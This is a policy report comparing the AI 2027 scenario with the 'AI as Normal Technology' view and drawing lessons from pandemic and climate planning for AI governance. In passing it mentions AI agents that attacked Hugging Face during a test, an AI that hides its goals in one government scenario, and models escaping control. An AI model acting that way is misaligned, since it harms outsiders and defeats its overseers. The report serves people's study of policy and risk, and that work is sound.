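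Both sides explain why companies would or would not keep control of their AI. In AI 2027, OpenBrain trusts Agent-4 too much because a rival is two months behind. Narayanan and Kapoor think that badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, and they cite self-driving cars as an example. Waymo, the most cautious of the four companies they compare, became the leader, while Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. But customers and regulators can react to a car crash because it happens in public, whereas they cannot watch an AI at work inside a laboratory.

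Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, one whose true size might be zero. They think research could clarify the danger, much as further measurements settled whether an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032, which astronomers in early 2025 had given about a 2% chance. They contrast this with nuclear war, where no measurement could settle whether it will happen. They conclude that governments should pay to gather evidence on misalignment before imposing drastic restrictions.

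"AI as Normal Technology" also argues against trusting probability estimates of AI catastrophe, because they rest neither on a record of similar events nor on a precise model. Its reasoning would therefore rule out judging Plan A by weighing it against the chance of early superintelligence. But an official who refuses to name a probability still has to choose, and her choice will imply one. Millett argues that attaching probabilities to business scenarios exposes hidden assumptions, and that argument applies to the official's choice too.

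### Resilience instead of restriction

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. It opposes nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or through bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation has practical problems. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become ever more intrusive. Nonproliferation would also leave a few companies supplying everyone, so one flaw could affect thousands of products, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If the restrictions then failed, a country that had relied on them would have few other defences.

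Officials face a dilemma because each side's remedy could worsen the danger the other side fears. Open-weight models let hospitals and security researchers prepare for attacks, and stop a few companies from accumulating power, but publishing such models would be a disaster if they could escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a compromise will work. They advise governments to begin with measures that help in either case. They would also "cautiously" promote competition and open models, and be ready to change course.

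| Decision | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI 2027 and its authors' later work |
|---|---|---|
| A company wants to publish a powerful model | usually allow it, so that defenders have it too | treat control of the model as critical, since nobody can recall a copy |
| Where to send inspectors | hospitals, airlines, lenders and other users of AI | data centres and the AI companies' own research |
| What to fund first | defences for schools, hospitals and power grids | technology to verify a deal with China |
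| How to deal with China | cooperate, and watch for careless adoption at home | agree on joint limits to the pace of AI |
| What to measure | how much people use AI, and for what | how much AI speeds up AI research |

Plan A does not fit neatly into the right-hand column. Narayanan and Kapoor might welcome its proposal to publish the methods for training models. But publication would come only after two governments had taken control of the chip supply, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that nonproliferation on anything like that scale is feasible.

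On China, "AI as Normal Technology" leaves a gap that matters to security officials. It argues that countries have no simple reason to race each other into careless use of AI, because the harm from accidents falls mostly on the country that causes them. It compares AI with nuclear power, which produced no arms race, unlike nuclear weapons. But it explicitly excludes military AI, and an argument about accidents does not address Vance's fear of living under Chinese AI.

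### What the two groups agree on

On 12 November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of AI 2027, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the newsletter of the magazine Asterisk. The statement came out of a workshop that July at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The participants spent two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft.

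Its eleven points depend on a definition of "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until something like strong AGI exists. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy it within ten years, the results will not be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed. The groups disagree about whether that will happen. Both thought it probably would not happen before 2029, though the AI 2027 group agreed "only barely".

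Both groups also expected AI to match expert humans on most existing tests within a few years, perhaps including the third version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score when it launched in March 2026 was about 0.5%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions. An official may find that alarming, but it gives her little help in choosing between the two groups, because both had said it could happen. Neither group would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

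Another shared expectation in the statement, that AI will not be able to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI, has held up less well. In 2026 AI as Normal Technology, commenting on an experiment by Google, acknowledged mounting evidence that agents can do certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Although the evidence was limited to those kinds of tasks, an official who had treated long autonomous work as a sign that AI was no longer normal would have had to decide whether that sign had appeared.

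Both groups want governments to require companies to be open about their safety measures. They also want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and officials with enough expertise to follow the technology. Neither would let current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Both say researchers have not solved alignment and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Both also think rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it would produce superintelligence.

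This is a substantial list, but the agreement does not cover the choices that would require the greatest sacrifices, such as whether to restrict open models or slow development. In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned that mixing the two accounts risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2026) takes a different approach, identifying two conditions for people to benefit from AI at all. People would have to keep meaningful control over their own lives while living alongside AI, and rival powers would have to remain stable enough to make that possible.

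### An account without a plot

The AI 2027 group often asks Narayanan and Kapoor what they expect the world to look like in 2027, and the two answer that it will look much like 2025. When the group presses them about 2035 or 2045, they decline to give a scenario. They argue that political choices could lead to very different futures, and that forecasting one in detail makes sense only to people who share AI 2027's assumptions.

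This probably loses them readers. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say that millions of people read AI 2027, while Prospect calls Narayanan and Kapoor's essay important "if much less hyped". The essay has no scene as memorable as the theft of Agent-2 in AI 2027, and no Vice President is known to have said he read it. Its stories are short and true, such as that of the factory that gained little from electricity, and none ends with the reader in danger.

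*AI as Normal Technology* attracted press coverage. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor count three opinion pieces in the *New York Times* within a month, one by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu. *The Economist* ran an article on the essay, and Narayanan presented it to development economists at a World Bank conference. His slides reduce the case to a few questions, including how soon AI will transform the economy and what policymakers should do.

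Many of these readers, such as economists who know the history of electrification, already thought about technology in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor report that people in charge of AI strategy at companies had reached similar views from experience, but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. The essay reassured them. An admirer writing on the website of the technology publisher O'Reilly compares the belief that AGI is near to a map that has shaped government policy and might be wrong. The Knight Institute later published a related argument by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi. In an extract on the blog beSpacific, *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they complain that writers on AGI treat it as a philosopher's stone that can dissolve human institutions.

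The essay's title also helped. A reviewer in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, expects it to become a "bumper-sticker-worthy catchphrase" for lawyers and policy specialists, and to invite misreading. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens suspects that the essay stays popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true. That wish doesn't show whether the essay is right, and a taste for frightening stories doesn't show whether AI 2027 is. But officials will probably be drawn to reassuring accounts as well as dramatic ones.

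A similar view also suited the White House for a time. Vance's remarks to Douthat about slow change and truck drivers came a month after the essay, though he may well have reached his view without it. The essay makes the same kind of point about truck drivers, who also inspect vehicles, guard freight and deal with customers. In August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, wrote on social media that the "doomer" narratives had been wrong. He pointed out that no company's model had pulled far ahead of the others.

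Narayanan and Kapoor noticed new interest in their work when many users found GPT-5 disappointing, but thought people were drawing the wrong lesson. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts slow effects even if models improve quickly, so the quality of a single model neither supports nor refutes it. Officials who adopt the normal technology view because one product disappointed them are likely to drop it when a later product alarms them.

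The "normal technology" account also has an advantage over scenarios with specific dates. Newspapers could report that AI 2027's doomsday had slipped, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect change over decades, which gives no specific date to miss. Their view is therefore harder to disprove, and if it is wrong, an official might not find out for a long time.

### The events of 2026

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had announced Mythos and restricted access to it, which gave officials something more immediate to react to than either account. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a roundtable on AI that a House subcommittee held on 16 April. Representative Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Dave Min, a Democrat, feared a revolution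 if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on his constituents. Many members brought up what Anthropic and other companies had disclosed.

In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "familiar pattern" in which a company releases a frightening model, officials scramble, and states move to pass laws, which prompts Congress to seek a national standard. That week Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity. Days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill. It would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, and give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It would also require large developers to write risk management plans before releasing new models and to report serious safety incidents, and it would protect whistleblowers.

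Apart from its limit on state laws, much of that draft resembles the joint statement of the previous November. There is no sign that the sponsors worked from the statement, but the overlap suggests that frightened officials who need provisions for a bill turn to measures that neither camp opposes.

The next month allows a rough comparison between the influence of a scenario and that of a real event. Axios previewed *AI 2040* on 9 July, and the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's own report. The kill-switch bill and Senator Hawley's inquiry both followed from the attack. Plan A contained a much fuller argument for government action, but the break-in at a real company gave legislators a victim, a suspect and documents to demand.

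Employees of the AI companies were also pressing for action. Their public statement had 1,134 signatures by 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir posted online (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). In September the heads of the leading companies adopted similar language.

Governments responded that month. On 25 September, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement described the dialogue as being on AI, Reuters reported. Four days later Trump and six technology companies signed a legally non-binding accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". On the day of the signing, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

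American officials had thus adopted the vocabulary of AI 2027's authors but not their policy. Both camps could support the incident channel and the auditors, though the joint statement asks governments to require transparency from companies, and the accord is voluntary. Kokotajlo also wants development slowed, and nothing in the accord does that.

Events therefore explain the timing of official action in 2026 much better than scenarios do, but they explain less about who interpreted those events. Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster, which owes a great deal to AI 2027, is probably part of why Hawley's subcommittee heard from him. Events can also involve storytelling. In April most members could not test Mythos and had to rely on Anthropic's description of it. In June Anthropic published evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, and the company's co-founder Jack Clark told Axios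 that the aim was to "give people a sense of what's coming", which is also the purpose of a scenario.

### How each camp read the same events

By Plan A's reasoning, every new incident strengthened the argument for more time. Just before the attack, Larsen had described the present course to Axios as a "really scary status quo".

Narayanan and Kapoor drew a different lesson from the spring's hacking scare. In 2026 the writer Derek Thompson accepted their view of jobs because unemployment was below 5% and even occupations that seemed vulnerable were growing. (National figures like these can hide losses among younger workers.) But he thought AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

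They answered that automated tools had for years been finding software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that defenders had benefited because everyone could use the tools. They conceded that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals and small agencies were at real risk. They thought restricting the best models might help briefly, but openly available models were only months behind, so governments should use those months to strengthen defences. They judged Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos for defence, important but insufficient.

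They also explained why officials favor restrictions. A president can act alone against a few companies, for instance by invoking the Defense Production Act, as in AI 2027's slowdown ending. Resilience requires cooperation among Congress, several agencies and thousands of local bodies, which American government does badly. Officials faced a similar choice after Dark Winter, when they bought smallpox vaccine but left hospitals without spare beds. On this reading, the normal technology account has trouble in Washington because its policy is hard to carry out, regardless of how well it is written.

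The Hugging Face attack fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account less well than a model that is good at finding software flaws does. They had argued that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and that a system would have to behave well in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones. These agents caused harm during a test, before any customer relied on them. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that better containment and stronger defences at Hugging Face were ordinary engineering measures, and that people discovered and stopped the attack. The joint statement had also called for everyone to treat AI systems as possibly misaligned. But the attack shows that a laboratory's own experiments can harm outsiders, so regulators who watch only hospitals, banks and airlines would have missed it.

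Proponents of the "normal technology" account acknowledge that AI self-improvement would count most against their view. Anthropic's evidence in June came from inside the company, and outsiders cannot easily check it. The last point of the joint statement, which asks companies to report rapid capability gains quickly and publicly, is therefore unusually important to both sides. Without such reports, officials have no good way to tell which of the two accounts is wrong.

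## What goes wrong when policy is built on one scenario?

Officials have to plan even when they cannot tell which AI scenario is wrong, and the easiest course is to pick one and prepare for it. The British government did this with pandemics. From 2005 until the eve of COVID-19, it ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk, and it had no plan for any other disease on that scale.

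### The influenza plan

Hallett (2024), who chairs Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19, concludes in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's 2019 risk assessment had two scenarios for infectious disease. In one, an influenza pandemic killed 820,000 people and made half the population ill. In the other, a new disease modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 killed 200 and made 2,000 ill. COVID-19 fell between the two, because it was a new disease that spread as widely as influenza.

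Choosing influenza was reasonable. Experts across the Western world considered it the greatest threat of its kind, and Hallett says it still is. The mistake was to assume that a plan for influenza would work for everything else, which officials summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The government's guidance described its worst cases as scenarios, not predictions, and a 2010 review had warned that people might confuse the two.

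Matt Hancock, health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry that another assumption did more damage. In its 2011 strategy, the government assumed that nobody could contain a new virus and planned to cope with up to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. Hancock had been responsible for that strategy for 18 months, so he had an interest in blaming the thinking behind it. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed, and England's chief medical officer "half" agreed.

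Exercise Cygnus, Britain's largest rehearsal of those years, started from the same assumption. Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people from government, the health service, local emergency groups and prisons responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic. According to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, with a vaccine ordered but not yet available and between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths expected. Participants considered mass burials and moving hospital patients into care homes. The exercise began too late for them to practise stopping the virus at the start. An official who rehearsed only the committee vote of October 2027 in AI 2027 would likewise get no practice at the earlier decisions that led to it.

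The exercise's report found that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. According to the UK government's *Annex A*, ministers accepted all 22 recommendations and took action on each. But according to Hallett, a ministerial committee asked in February 2017 for plans covering pandemics with different characteristics, and for work on more radical ways to slow transmission. Neither request reached the work plan that April, and the board in charge did not meet for a year before November 2019. Both accounts can be true, because officials can start work on a recommendation without finishing it.

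Britain had also simulated a coronavirus outbreak. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, involved 50 confirmed cases of MERS and about 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people the year before, and agreed on 12 actions. The health department assigned none of them to anyone, and never finished a briefing on South Korea or a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. Writing a second scenario therefore did little good by itself. The head of the government's emergency planning unit told the inquiry that the unit lacked the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic.

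The narrow plan clearly harmed the response. When the virus arrived, the government abandoned its strategy, improvised a lockdown, and built mass testing from scratch. The number of lives a broader plan would have saved can only be inferred. South Korea and Taiwan expanded testing and tracing quickly, but they had learned from serious outbreaks, and Cygnus had found Britain unready even for influenza. Hallett says only that some of the cost "may have been avoided".

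### A worst case that became "business as usual"

Many people who used the climate scenario RCP8.5 made a different mistake, treating an extreme case as the expected one. RCP8.5, published in 2011 for use in climate models, projects greenhouse gases up to 2100. In this scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use grows fivefold, as Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) explain in *On the death of RCP8.5*. Its designers chose it from about the 90th percentile of the scenarios that assumed no new climate policy. But the energy modellers who built such scenarios and the climate scientists who used them did not communicate well, and many people came to describe RCP8.5 as "business as usual".

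In January 2020, Hausfather and Peters asked readers of *Nature* to "stop using the worst-case scenario for climate warming as the most likely outcome". The climate scientist Michael Mann objected in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), contrasting Hausfather's estimate of about 3°C of warming with the 3–5°C usually cited from earlier projections. Other defenders of the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, argued that total emissions so far had closely followed it, and critics replied that two milder scenarios fitted better on the same test. Gavin (2020), in *BAU wow wow* on a blog run by climate scientists, was happy to drop the label "business as usual" but thought the change "not very substantive".

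Climate researchers have since replaced the scenario. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the next set of scenarios, which will inform the next report of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. They call the emissions of RCP8.5's successor "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. They also call plausibility a subjective judgement and decline to give any scenario a probability. RealClimate (2026), the blog that had defended the old scenario's usefulness, responded that scientists had planned the replacement for years and that every new round of modelling gets a new set of scenarios.

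The misreading distorted at least one important measure, the world's progress in limiting warming. Hausfather and colleagues expect about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. Comparing this with RCP8.5 would suggest that policy and technology had prevented 1.7°C. Hausfather and colleagues instead compare it with the average of the scenarios without new policy, about 3.5°C, which gives a reduction of 0.7°C.

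The evidence of harm to policy is weaker. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *RCP8.5* argues that the extreme climate scenario of that name misinformed numerous costly regulations. The institute campaigns against such regulation, and to prove its case it would need to find rules that fail a cost test when a middle scenario replaces the extreme one. Some planners were also right to use the extreme case. An engineer designing a sea wall needs to know how bad things could get, but she should also know that the extreme case is not the forecast.

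Scenarios can also stay in use after the facts have changed. The emissions paths for the previous round of climate modelling started in 2015, but the last model runs finished around 2020, when the first five years of the period they projected had already passed. Researchers who study the effects of climate change could begin their work only after that.

### A failed forecast and the risk behind it

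On 17 May 2026 President Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE" about the end of RCP8.5, according to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*. He claimed that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. But the change concerned how much people will emit, not how dangerous a given amount of warming would be. Hausfather and colleagues put the chance of 4°C or more under current policies at about 2%, and Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* also says that warming above 4°C remains possible. Trump's post shows how an opponent of climate policy can use a retired scenario, but it isn't evidence that retiring the scenario changed any decision, because his administration was already rolling back climate policy.

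Britain's experience of swine flu is better evidence that failed forecasts make officials complacent, because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry could examine what officials did afterwards. The 2009 influenza pandemic was mild for most people, and much of the country's stock of vaccines and protective equipment stayed in storage. Hallett, the inquiry's chair, concludes that this lulled governments into "a false sense of security". Seven years later, the pandemic exercise Cygnus showed that local organisations were relying more on their memories of 2009 than on written plans. Complacency had other causes too, including tight budgets.

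There is little evidence that revising an AI forecast makes policymakers lose interest for long. The revised dates of AI 2027 angered a White House adviser, but within months the administration was responding to an AI model that had alarmed it.

A missed date should change an estimate by a calculable amount. The invented forecaster from the start of this report gave an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 18% in 2028 and 14% in 2029. If 2027 passes without it and she learns nothing else, she divides each remaining figure by 0.8. Her estimate of the chance that it happens by the end of 2029 falls from 52% to 40%, but her estimate for 2028 rises from 18% to 22.5%. An official who dropped the subject at the start of 2028 would be doing so just as the forecaster's estimate of the risk for that year had risen.

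### A story that helps its own plot along

Some critics think AI 2027 and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* encourage the race with China that both describe. Richard Ngo made this complaint about the AI Futures Project's work. The "Manhattan Project" recommendation that followed Aschenbrenner's essay can look like an example.

A simple model shows how a story about a race could help cause one. Suppose an American official scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 10. If both countries are careful, the score is 10. If only America races, it is 8, because racing is risky even for the winner. If both race, it is 4, and if only China races, it is 0. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that China will race. Being careful then scores 10(1 − *p*) on average, and racing scores 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, so being careful scores higher only if *p* is below one third. A vivid story about Chinese spies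 and a giant Chinese data centre might raise her estimate from 25% to 40%, and she would switch to racing. Officials in Beijing who saw this would have reason to raise their own estimate of an American race, which would make the race in the story more likely.

But AI 2027 also has an ending in which the race kills everyone. If she believes that part, the score when both countries race falls from 4 to 0, and care beats racing at every value of *p* below 100%. The same scenario can lead a reader to favor racing or care, depending on which part she believes. Vance's answer about a pause suggests that he gave more weight to China. Aschenbrenner, who wanted America to win, gave his readers less reason to favor care.

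In the late 1950s many in Washington feared a "missile gap", wrongly believing that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had no more than about 25 launchers and that the United States was ahead. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. There were other motives, including rivalry between the armed services, so even here it is hard to say how much the false belief contributed.

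The harm from the AI scenarios is still an inference. Washington and Beijing were competing over chips before either scenario appeared, and the commissioner who proposed the "Manhattan Project" gave his own reasons for it. Congress has not funded the project, and in September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. A scenario could instead prevent the events it describes by persuading governments to slow down, which would make the forecast look wrong.

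### AI measures that depend on the plot

Officials can make all of these mistakes less likely by asking which parts of a scenario a measure depends on. The two assumptions in AI 2027 that matter most for policy are that very powerful AI arrives within a few years and that one company leads.

| Measure | Does it need a short timeline? | Does it need a single leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, audits, protection for whistleblowers | no | no |
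| Stronger defences for hospitals and power grids | no | no |
| Research on how to verify a deal with China | no, but starting late is costly if time is short | no |
| Protecting model weights from theft | no, but the benefit grows with the model's abilities | no, but it must cover every company near the front |
| Cutting the computing power used to automate AI research | mostly, since the cost falls now | no, but an exempt company would pull ahead |
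| A government programme to reach AGI first | yes | no, but it could create one |
| Giving one company its rivals' computing power | yes | yes |

In AI 2027's happier ending, the government transfers rival companies' computing power to the leading American company. This assumes a clear leader, but American companies have stayed much closer together than the scenario predicted. A government that had followed this plan would have had to pick a winner and could not easily have taken the computing power back. Audits would have been useful whichever company was ahead.

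A measure can be worth adopting even if the case for it depends on a short timeline. If an official thinks AI will soon automate its own research, cutting the computing power for that work may be the most valuable thing she can do. But she should know that the case for cutting it weakens with every year the expected date moves later, while the case for better hospital defences does not.

### The scenario nobody wrote down

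An official who rejects AI 2027 as far-fetched still assumes some future, usually one much like the present. Nobody has to defend that assumption because it isn't written down. George Osborne, who ran the British Treasury from 2010 to 2016, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he knew of no Western finance ministry that had planned for asking a whole population to stay at home for months. In effect, those ministries had assumed this would not happen.

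Delay can also do irreversible harm. The world keeps warming for as long as carbon dioxide emissions stay above zero, and nobody can recall a powerful AI model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Acting can do lasting damage too, as it did to some of the health workers the United States vaccinated against smallpox after Dark Winter. An official has to compare the harm from mistakenly waiting with the harm from mistakenly acting.

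As a rough comparison, suppose the British government had considered spending £1 billion a year on laboratories and contact tracers that it could expand in an emergency. Health officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, and Hallett reports that COVID-19 will cost the government more than £376 billion. If a new pandemic of any kind had the same chance and the same cost, the expected cost would be 0.03 × £376 billion, or about £11.3 billion a year. The programme would pay for itself if it cut that by 9%, before counting any lives saved. At half the probability, it would need to cut the expected cost by 18%.

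But at 3% a year, there is about a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) that a decade passes without a pandemic, in which case a minister who made the right decision would have spent £10 billion with no visible benefit. This is one reason Hallett, following the Royal Academy of Engineering, wants officials to give less weight to likelihood and more to consequences. That is sensible where nobody can estimate the likelihood well, but officials who ignored likelihood altogether would have to pay for protection against every frightening scenario, however unlikely.

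The same method works for AI. In this example, which uses invented numbers, losing control of AI would cost 1,000 units. Light measures, such as audits and incident reports, cost 2 units and reduce that loss by a tenth. A drastic slowdown costs 100 units and halves the loss. The table gives the expected total cost of each choice.

| Chance of the danger | Do nothing | Light measures | Drastic slowdown |
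|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 11 | 105 |
| 10% | 100 | 92 | 150 |
| 30% | 300 | 272 | 250 |

Light measures beat doing nothing once the chance exceeds 2%, and the slowdown beats light measures only above about 25%. If the loss is ten times larger, these thresholds fall to 0.2% and about 2.5%, which is why a story that ends in extinction can seem to justify almost any measure. The case for the slowdown then depends on whether it would really halve the loss. If it only provoked a secret race, it would cost 100 units and prevent none of the loss, however large the danger.

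The government could also wait. Suppose the danger has a 30% chance of being real, a year's delay would show whether it is, and a slowdown would still work afterwards. The government would then slow down only if necessary, at an expected total cost of 0.3 × (100 + 500), or 180 units, compared with 250 for acting at once. But the danger could arrive before the evidence and cost the full 1,000. Waiting still has the lower expected cost unless the chance of that, given that the danger is real, exceeds 58%. If the danger has a 60% chance of being real, the limit falls to 17%.

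Officials can require companies to report sudden gains in what their AI systems can do. Governments would then be more likely to have evidence before they need to act, and could wait longer before doing anything drastic.

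## How can scenarios inform policy without one of them dominating it?

Before COVID-19, the British government had two scenarios for infectious disease but a plan for only one, so having several scenarios is not enough to keep one from dominating. Think tanks and governments that work on AI have tried four ways to prevent this: writing sets of contrasting scenarios, attaching probabilities and warning signs to them, looking for measures that work in most of them, and having officials act out a crisis. All four are sensible, but there is very little evidence that any of them changes what governments decide.

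### Choosing the futures in a set

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that might shape AI's future and cut them to nine. It kept factors that could change large decisions and did not simply follow from one another. It dropped job losses, for instance, because they depend largely on how well AI can work on its own. It then turned each factor into a yes-or-no question, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

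Nine such questions have 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers. The Centre's staff removed the combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with the help of 20 outside experts. The five it published are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

The staff chose to leave out futures in which powerful open-weight models circulate without large-scale misuse. They thought misuse mattered more for policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, though they did not think the omitted futures unlikely. An official considering a ban on open models should know that the Centre chose its scenarios partly to show what could go wrong.

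GO-Science used the same technique, morphological analysis, for its first AI scenarios in 2023. Its staff and more than 70 experts picked five uncertainties and described two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Checking every outcome against every other reduced these to 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. For the June 2026 edition, GO-Science separated job losses from the adoption of AI, since AI can spread widely without replacing workers. It now scores each future from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. Slow Burn, its calmest future, scores 1 for capability and 4 for security, while Take-Off scores 5 for capability and 1 for security.

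In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote a simpler set of scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The main scenarios differ only in how fast AI improves, and each includes ratings of AI on nine scales, including language, creativity and robotic intelligence.

| Set | What varies | Stories | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
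| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | mainly the speed of progress, and whether one developer dominates | five, with two endings each | considered but not given |
| OECD, February 2026 | the speed of progress | four, with eight variants | not given |
| GO-Science, June 2026 | six scored uncertainties | five | outside its scope |

Sets of scenarios go out of date, as single scenarios do. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and could not rule out that AI would still be at roughly the same level in 2030. Four months after their paper, GO-Science published scenarios in which even the lowest capability score describes systems substantially better than those of 2026.

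The sets also share contributors. Hobbs, Docherty, Kokotajlo and Lifland were all among the Centre's outside experts, and Hobbs also advised GO-Science. This overlap probably improved the sets, but it makes agreement between them weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had worked separately.

### Dull sets and favourite stories

A set of scenarios is harder to read than a single story because none of the scenarios is meant as a prediction. News coverage of a set can also be sober. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) has an accurate headline that is unlikely to prompt wide public discussion.

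One scenario can dominate even when a report presents several. GO-Science's Take-Off resembles AI 2027, with a leaked memo, an AI that hides its goals, and China close behind, and readers may well remember it better than Slow Burn. Readers may also settle on the middle scenario, as Shell's managers did when planners gave them three. The OECD's four scenarios have no middle one, but GO-Science sorts its five into slowed, continued and accelerated progress, which makes "continued" the obvious choice for a cautious official. The evidence for this habit comes from Shell, and there is no comparable evidence about officials reading AI scenarios.

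Departments can also narrow a set of scenarios themselves. The health department in England assumed that highly capable AI would exist and kept only the three GO-Science scenarios in which it does, because it thought the important question was how the health system would use and govern the technology. Testing plans against only these scenarios is a reasonable way to find strains on hospitals and care homes, but it cannot expose plans that would fail if AI disappoints, such as training fewer staff because software is expected to do the work.

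GO-Science says that departments across government have used its scenarios and that they are in regular demand. Its account of the health department's exercise describes how staff adapted the scenarios and whom they interviewed, but names no policy that changed as a result.

### Probabilities and warning signs

GO-Science argues that uncertainty, unlike risk, does not go away with more data or probability calculations. The Centre wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it, without being distracted by which was more likely. But the health department still had to choose which futures to plan for, and that choice implied some view of how likely they were.

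Assigning a probability to each of GO-Science's five scenarios would be awkward because they overlap: the real future may combine parts of several, so the probabilities need not add up to 100%. The three speeds of progress do not overlap, so an official can divide 100% among them and use the scenarios to illustrate each speed. This avoids the inflation in Tetlock's exercises, where each new scenario raised the total probability.

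GO-Science also advises departments to ask how they would know which future they were moving towards, and what they would have to measure. A warning sign is useful if it is much more likely in some futures than in others. Suppose an official gives a 30% chance to AI progress slowing, 50% to it continuing and 20% to a take-off. She then estimates how likely two events would be in each future by the end of 2027. One is a new record on a well-known coding test, and the other is AI speeding up the whole of AI research at least threefold, which is the Centre's definition of automated AI R&D.

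| | Slows | Continues | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of a coding record in this future | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| Estimate after a coding record | 22% | 55% | 23% |
| Chance of threefold research speed in this future | 2% | 10% | 70% |
| Estimate if research speeds up threefold | 3% | 26% | 71% |
| Estimate if it does not | 37% | 56% | 7% |

To update her estimate for a future, she multiplies it by the chance of the event in that future, then divides by the sum of these products for all three futures. If research speeds up, her estimate for a take-off rises from 20% to 71% (0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, divided by 0.196). Learning whether research had sped up would change her estimates a great deal either way, while the coding record would make headlines but barely change them.

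The computing power used in training is also a poor early sign. In the Centre's projections, the largest training runs initially grow 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, so after one year they differ by a factor of only 1.4. Scores on RE-Bench, the test of AI research tasks, distinguish the scenarios sooner. The Centre assumes they rise by 0.05–0.1 a year under gradual progress and 0.2–0.25 under fast progress, though it expects the test to stop being informative at a score of about 1.7.

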